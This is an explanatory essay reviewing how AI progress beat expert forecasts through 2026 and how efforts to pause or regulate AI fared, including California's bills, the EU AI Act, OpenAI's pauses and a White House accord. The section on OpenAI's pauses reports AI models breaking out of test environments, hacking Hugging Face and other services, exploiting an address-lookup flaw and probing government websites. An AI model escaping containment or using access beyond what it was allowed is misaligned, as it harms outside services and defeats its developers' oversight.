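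The domain experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters' accuracy did not correlate significantly with how dangerous they thought AI or nuclear weapons would be over the rest of the century, so the results don't show whose long-term views deserve more trust.

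Participants had some warning that AI might outpace their forecasts. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. Their median forecast for MATH in June 2022 was about 13%, but a Google model scored about 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasts in Steinhardt's contest for 2023 were also too low, and those of AI experts were lower still. Expertise helped in one contest and not in the other, but the forecasts were too low each time.

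### How a no-change forecast could still do well

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute measures accuracy in standard deviations of the participants' scores. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the third percentile. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for that is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

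A no-change forecast did very well in the tournament even though AI changed so much. The institute's explanation is that many of the questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. For example, a simplified tournament might have 38 yes-or-no questions, four about AI results that occur and 34 about upheavals that never come.

| Forecaster | Chance given to the four AI results | Chance given to the 34 upheavals | Brier score |
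|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% | 0.105 |
| Individual who overrates rare events | 10% | 16% | 0.108 |
| Individual who doesn't | 10% | 5% | 0.088 |
| Trend follower | 60% | 0% | 0.017 |

The no-change rule gets the worst possible score on all four AI questions but still beats the first individual. That individual gave the actual AI results a probability of only 10%, which scores only slightly better, and small errors on the other 34 questions, where little changed, outweigh this advantage. The trend follower does best because AI was changing steadily and the other subjects were not. Many of the real questions were about quantities, and the real trend rule was less accurate than this one, but the same arithmetic applies.

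The tournament therefore supports the status-quo argument for a broad mix of questions about the world, but it is not evidence for a no-change forecast on AI benchmarks, because the rule scored well on other subjects.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who followed AI closely did better. Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress over the year, and 421 people answered. Most were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, later compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores here include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024.

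| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts' reference result) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

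On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts missed by an average of 10 points, while a no-change forecast would have missed by 30. The no-change forecast would have come close only on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecasters predicted too high a score.

Forecasters did worst on Cybench, where the existing trend continued. Some had ignored that trend because the problems looked hard. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

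The same forecasters were less accurate about events outside the benchmarks. OpenAI rates the dangers of its own models, and they gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for biological and similar weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than they would have scored by answering 50% each time. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

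Forecasters who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Someone can correctly predict next year's benchmark scores and still be wrong about their consequences.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more prominent people. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

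In LEAP's first survey, experts forecast the best score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that typically take mathematicians hours or days to solve. At the time, the best model had solved 19% of them in Epoch's tests.

| Deadline | Public's median | Experts' median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | about 41% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
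| End of 2030 | 50% | 75% | |

The 94% comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Models passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than four years early. The result for 2025 fell just inside the typical expert's range, but that expert saw only a one-in-four chance of a score above 70% by the end of 2027.

Trend forecasts would have been closer but still too low. The score rose from 19% in mid-April 2025 to about 41% at the end of December. A straight line through those points gives about 62% for mid-September 2026. An S-shaped curve like the one that fitted the spread of electric motors gives 67%, because it assumes the odds of solving a problem, which had risen 2.9-fold, would do so again. The actual figure was 94%, so progress had sped up.

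Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether to expect the faster rate or the older one, so he often chose a figure halfway between them. He also thought of progress in percentage points, though at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

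In the fourth LEAP survey, in November and December 2025, experts forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected it to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

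LEAP's experts also forecast broad scenarios for 2030. On average, they gave 23% to "rapid" progress, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer treatments on its own, and 28% to "slow" progress, in which AI improves little beyond its 2025 level. Panelists were predicting which description the panel would choose in 2030, and the institute corrected its wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the result had been misreported. The experts gave the slow scenario too much weight, given what happened on FrontierMath within about a year.

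### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) confirms the widely reported forecast that AI had a 20% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030. The experts' medians were 10% for 2027 and 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance for 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

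Other forecasters were no bolder. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a median of December 2035, but that question required AI to do it alone and have the proof published in a journal.

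In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. The same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

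Many of LEAP's sceptics had relied on base rates. One problem solved in 25 years suggests a yearly chance of about 4%, and a chance over five years of

1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18%

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, preferred to count from when mathematicians first posed the problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he put their average age at roughly 100 years. Seven problems over 100 years make 700 problem-years with one solution, so the chance that at least one of the remaining six would be solved within five years was about 6 × 5 ÷ 700, or 4%. Both figures are based on how fast human mathematicians worked, which was a poor reference class once a machine could do much of the searching.

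Mayland gave AI a 40% chance by 2030, twice the median, mainly because of a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 Hassabis had said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI published its solution about two months after that period ended. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve it first, but his timing was far more accurate than the panel's. Panelists who gave low probabilities mostly ignored his remark or dismissed it as corporate publicity.

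The 20% forecast depended on the Clay Institute's approval as well as on what AI could do. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the institute does, and the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. A forecaster who saw a 40% chance of a solution by 2028, and a 50% chance that the institute would then accept it in time, would have answered 20%.

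Under these rules, no proof from 2026 can count by the end of 2027, so the question for that date will almost certainly resolve No. An expert who gave AI no chance of solving a Millennium problem by then will get a perfect score, even though AI solved one more than a year before the deadline. To count for the 2030 question, a proof must be published by the end of 2028. Alpöge released code instead of a conventional paper, so the waiting period for the Riemann hypothesis may not have started.

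### Time horizons

A benchmark stops being informative when models solve nearly all its problems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert an hour.

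In LEAP's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The longest until then was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

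The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months implied a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. For more recent models, the figure had been doubling about every four months, a rate that would give 6.4 hours at the end of 2026. Todd had predicted 6 hours and wrote in late October that this seemed on track. Both he and the experts had therefore forecast that a trend would continue, but they used trends from different periods.

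The panel's longer forecasts implied a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in mid-2030 would mean doubling about once every three years. Medians for separate questions may not fit a single forecast, but few people who expected the recent trend to continue could have given both answers. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from METR's May result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

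### Whether benchmark scores reflect useful ability

Sceptics can accept all these results and still argue that a benchmark measures little except skill at that benchmark. Epoch AI gives good reasons for caution. Companies tune their models to do well on prominent tests. The tasks in RE-Bench are tidy, with quick feedback on whether an attempt has worked. A real research project can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

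Some benchmarks are also very small. A reader of the institute's post on LiveCodeBench Pro noted that GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five of 15 problems. With so few problems, the model's true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Four earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The experts' forecast for 2030 was probably still far too low, but 15 problems are too few to measure the error precisely.

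In mathematics, the sceptics' reply has failed. One mathematician on the panel argued that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd also expected a large gap between answering FrontierMath questions, which have known answers, and discovering something new, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution in the same month that Todd reports a 94% score on FrontierMath. The solution was not a fluke, since AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

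Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof and a model can keep trying until one works. No program can check in the same way whether a business plan is sound or a patient needs surgery. The evidence from ordinary work is more mixed. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work in the United States at the end of 2025, when most panelists had expected 4%. AI Digest's respondents also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

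People were finding AI more useful than forecasters had predicted, but 5.7% is still a small share of work for models that could already win an olympiad gold medal. Benchmark scores are good evidence of what models can do on clearly defined tasks with checkable results, but much weaker evidence of how soon employers will reorganise work around those models.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Several famous forecasts about AI were too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that uses AI models to help check its verdicts, had settled five by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong:

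- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.

The site looks for the most attention-grabbing predictions, so four misses out of five is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Hinton's forecast was about accuracy, but the site judged it by employment, and the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. An AI system could read scans better than a radiologist and still not replace the radiologist's other work. The one forecast the site counts as correct is the olympiad gold medal, which it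 credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, although he had said only that the chance was above 16%.

Many of the company leaders' forecasting errors were about timing. Todd found that leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take between six and 18. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario of very rapid progress. Its writers estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed it describes. At 80%, a development that the scenario placed 18 months ahead would take about 22 months. That error is much smaller than LEAP's on FrontierMath, though the *AI 2027* forecasters are assessing their own accuracy.

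Forecasters who were right about AI models have often been wrong about how people would respond to them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, who had studied the Good Judgment Project's methods and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, correctly predicted that text generators would become chatbots, and that chatbots would write out their reasoning and then start to act as agents. He also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, including a Christian one. He now says the propaganda was milder than he had feared, and the split did not happen.

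Nardo's explanation is that Kokotajlo and others predicted capabilities by extending steady trends, and no such trend exists for political decisions. *AI 2027* has also been less accurate about politics than about technology. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track. It also predicted that China's government would centralise the country's AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are still competing with one another.

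## Attempts to regulate or pause AI, 2023 to 2026

While AI models were beating most experts' forecasts, campaigners and politicians were trying to slow down or regulate the companies that build them. The table tracks six well-known proposals, one of which would have stopped American states from regulating AI.

| Proposal | What its backers wanted | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | No company agreed |
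| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety duties and legal liability for developers of the largest models | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Signed on 29 September 2025 |
| Bar on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | Ten years in which states could not enforce their AI laws | Failed twice |
| EU AI Act, 2021 | Rules for AI across the European Union | Law since August 2024, with a later proposal to delay major parts |
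| Binding federal safety rules in the United States | Compulsory safety standards for the most powerful models | No law from Congress |

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

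Any company could defeat this proposal by continuing its work, and a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its rivals. No government imposed a moratorium. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and in July Musk announced an AI company of his own. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have met the letter's terms for a while without agreeing to them.

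### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. Both chambers passed the bill easily in August 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

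The base rate for vetoes would have misled a forecaster here. Newsom vetoed about 16% of the bills that reached him in 2024, which suggests an 84% chance that he would sign this one, but most of those bills had no rich and organised opponents.

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener had dropped the vetoed bill's liability for catastrophes, shutdown requirement and compulsory audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. Anyone who predicted in 2024 that California would soon regulate the most advanced models was right, but had probably imagined a much stronger law.

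### The attempts to bar state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed by one vote a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the bar. Supporters tried to attach a similar bar to the annual defence bill, but Republican leaders gave up in December after members of both parties objected.

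President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law.

Under the status quo, states could legislate on AI, so the failure in Congress left them free to make more changes. In 2025, 38 states adopted around 100 measures on AI. A forecaster who correctly predicted that Congress would do nothing could still have been badly wrong about how much AI law Americans would get.

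### Europe's law and its delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which was released during the negotiations. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models in late 2023. The final text reserves the strictest duties for the most powerful of them. To get a deal, the European Parliament gave up its demand for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places.

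The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, after dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year delay, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In November the Commission proposed delaying the rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission had more control over the timetable than any outside forecaster, but it changed its position within five months, partly because of lobbying and partly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

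### Federal rules in the United States

President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government in October 2023. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Neither president needed anyone else's consent for these decisions.

Congress did not replace it. Its Republican majority mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). In April 2025, Congress passed a narrower law, with almost no opposition, that requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. In August 2026, after a series of security incidents, lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its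 new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused twice in 2026. A forecaster who favoured the status quo would probably have doubted that any AI company would pause that year, because none had agreed to in 2023.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets danger thresholds for the company's models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the August pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. OpenAI therefore went 30 months, from January 2024 to June 2026, without such a pause. By Laplace's rule, the chance of one in the following month was about 3%.

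In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework committed the company to pausing development at that threshold. From then on, the 3% base rate was of little use. A forecast depended on whether OpenAI would keep its promise, and forecasters had no track record to judge that by. Even a forecaster who gave OpenAI only a 50% chance of keeping it would have put the chance of a pause at 16 times the base rate.

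OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that for two weeks the company did no reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, as did many other jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

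Its main rival, Anthropic, changed position at about the same time. On 14 August it said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

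OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. Experimental models had used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach outside services, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. Forecasters should expect this too, since more capable models will keep testing the company's defences.

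Together, these pauses lasted about 25 days, compared with the six months the 2023 letter requested, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's work. The letter had asked all companies to stop at once, in a way that outsiders could verify. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

OpenAI's incentives had also changed since 2023. It now had to account for an embarrassing breach and follow a published rule. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Because the pause was short, rivals also had little time to pull ahead.

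A longer or joint pause would still face the problem that defeated the 2023 letter. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rival companies, but agreement looked difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Trump told reporters in late September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

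### The White House Accord

A few days later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. They promised internal safety controls, an internal team to monitor those controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

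The original text had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December after meeting with the companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
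| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

A year earlier, few people would have expected Trump to ask AI companies for safety audits. But the Accord needed no vote in Congress, and its promises are easy to keep. A company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract, because the Accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and the last promise is only to "aim" to hold a meeting.

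The companies will therefore probably keep most of their promises by 31 December, but a forecast that they will keep all of them is riskier. Six companies made three promises each. If each of the 18 promises independently had a 97% chance of being kept on time, the chance that all would be is 0.97¹⁸, or about 58%. The real figure is probably higher, because the companies face the same public pressure and none wants to be the only one to miss the date.

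None of this is law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the Accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The measures in force differ mainly in what happens to a company that ignores them:

| Measure | Status | Consequence for a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
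| EU AI Act, where its rules already apply | Binding | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst violations |
| OpenAI's pauses | Voluntary | No legal penalty for resuming early |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No legal penalty, though the White House could criticise it publicly |

The Accord could still lead to a law. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But the Accord could also make a law less likely, because the president could argue that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

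### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next morning, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a strong AI bill would pass in the first few months of 2027. Hashim expected it to go further than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democrat, and to require testing and approval of the most powerful models.

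There are good reasons to think a federal law is more likely now. Democrats will control the committees and the agenda from January, and they are planning many AI bills. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the party can't wait until 2028. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats, which would leave them needing only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. The AI industry's political groups spent heavily and did badly, so members of Congress have less reason to fear them. Some AI companies also now say publicly that they want a way to coordinate a slowdown.

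The main counterargument is that Trump is still president and can veto any federal bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with 56 senators and 261 representatives, the top of Hashim's range for the House, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to vote against their own party's president.

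Hashim thinks the defeat could make Trump more willing to sign. That is possible, and the Accord suggests Trump sees some political value in AI safety. But he would probably want a federal law to override state laws, as he has tried before, and many Democrats want states to keep their powers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though the new Congress could add a federal standard.

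Public anger does not always lead to legislation either. After the 2016 election, many members of Congress wanted to regulate social media, but Congress never passed meaningful rules, and judges and juries did most of the regulating. The journalist Casey Newton warns that the same could happen with AI, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Hashim also accepts that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the midterm result is weaker evidence of a mandate on AI than some Democrats suggest.

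A forecaster can estimate the two main steps, passage and signature, separately. Before the election, for example, a forecaster might have given Congress a 20% chance of passing a binding safety law by the end of 2027, and Trump a 40% chance of letting it take effect.

| | Congress passes it | Trump lets it take effect | Law by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the election | 20% | 40% | 8% |
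| After it, Trump unmoved | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| After it, Trump more willing | 55% | 60% | 33% |

The inputs are guesses, but they show why the election can justify a large increase in the probability of a law and still leave it below 50%. To reach even odds, a forecaster would have to give each step a probability of about 71%. The steps are also linked, because Democrats could weaken a bill until Trump accepted it, or send him a strong one, expecting a veto, and campaign on it in 2028.

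The chance of a law within the first few months of 2027 is even lower, because a new Congress usually enacts few laws in its first year. Hashim also predicted only that a bill would pass, which leaves the president's decision open. A forecasting question on "passage" could therefore resolve Yes while one on "enactment" resolved No.

### How quickly institutions responded

The voluntary measures came much faster than the laws.

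| Response | Starting point | Approximate time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Hugging Face hack, July 2026 | Weeks |
| White House Accord | Hugging Face hack, July 2026 | Two months |
| SB 53 | Introduction of SB 1047, February 2024 | 20 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | 39 months |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the first two rows start with an incident and the others with a draft law. But the difference is large, and it matters when the technology changes quickly. METR originally estimated that, over the long run, the length of task AI models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in 20 months and nearly fiftyfold in 39. By the time legislators finish writing rules for today's models, companies will probably have replaced those models.

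The list is much weaker evidence of how often proposals succeed. Two of the six became law, but even if the six were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. In fact, they are the proposals that attracted the most attention, and they are not independent, since SB 53 exists partly because SB 1047 failed. Adding New York's law on advanced AI models, which the governor signed in December 2025 after weakening it, would raise the count to three out of seven.

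Several of the failed proposals later returned in weaker form. California passed a transparency law after its governor vetoed a liability bill, and companies that had ignored a call for a six-month pause later stopped some of their work for a few weeks. A forecaster could have bet correctly against every original proposal and still been wrong to conclude that nothing would happen. A sensible starting estimate for the next binding law is 20 months or more. The timing of the next voluntary pause depends more on when another model breaks out of its test environment.

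## Forecasts that AI will transform the economy

Some forecasters expect AI to take over nearly all office work within a few years, while others expect it to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Both groups know about the benchmark records and the mathematical proofs, but they disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development and how quickly businesses could put better models to use.

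### From normal technology to an intelligence explosion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and clarified it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI does good or harm only when people use it, and that first companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. A better model doesn't make a hospital rewrite its procedures any sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades.

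Most of these obstacles lie outside the models, so AI that improved its own design would not remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tell readers not to adopt their view when a new model disappoints or drop it after a breakthrough. This is consistent with their argument, but it means only evidence about how people use AI can count against their view. They expected 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025" and declined to describe 2035 or 2045.

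The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

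The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November 2026, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Others think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may come soon, but that little will change until it does. They point out that anyone in 2021 who saw today's coding agents, and heard that any business could rent them cheaply, would have expected far more disruption than has occurred. If this view is right, safety plans that count on weaker AI transforming the world first are likely to fail.

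Critics reply that "nothing ever happens" is a reasonable rule only if "nothing" means no departure from existing trends, and that the trends in AI lead to dramatic change. Years ago, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy grows at about 3%. Neither doubling has happened, so the test is unresolved.

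### The burden of proof

At first, many people find these forecasts too wild to believe. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this reaction usually rests on an unstated base rate. Someone who doubts that a start-up will be the next Google, for example, is thinking of all the start-ups that weren't. He put the chance of AI that could do essentially all the work of advancing science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

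Karnofsky also put the chance that this is the most important century in history at 15–30%. A sceptic could object that only one of a great many centuries can be the most important. Karnofsky replied that if humanity has a 10% chance of starting to settle the galaxy in the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. By Bayes' rule, raising that chance to 15% takes evidence about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Karnofsky thought much of that evidence was available without studying AI, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

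### Four reference classes

**Earlier general-purpose technologies.** Electric motors took nearly 40 years to supply half the power in American factories. At the same pace, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, AI would do half of all work around 2060. But AI could spread faster because workers can use it on computers they already have, whereas owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electricity. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power 17 years after Edison's first stations. AI was assisting with 5.7% of American work three years after ChatGPT's release, although assisting with a task is a looser standard than powering a machine. Unlike electricity, AI could also help to improve itself by doing research.

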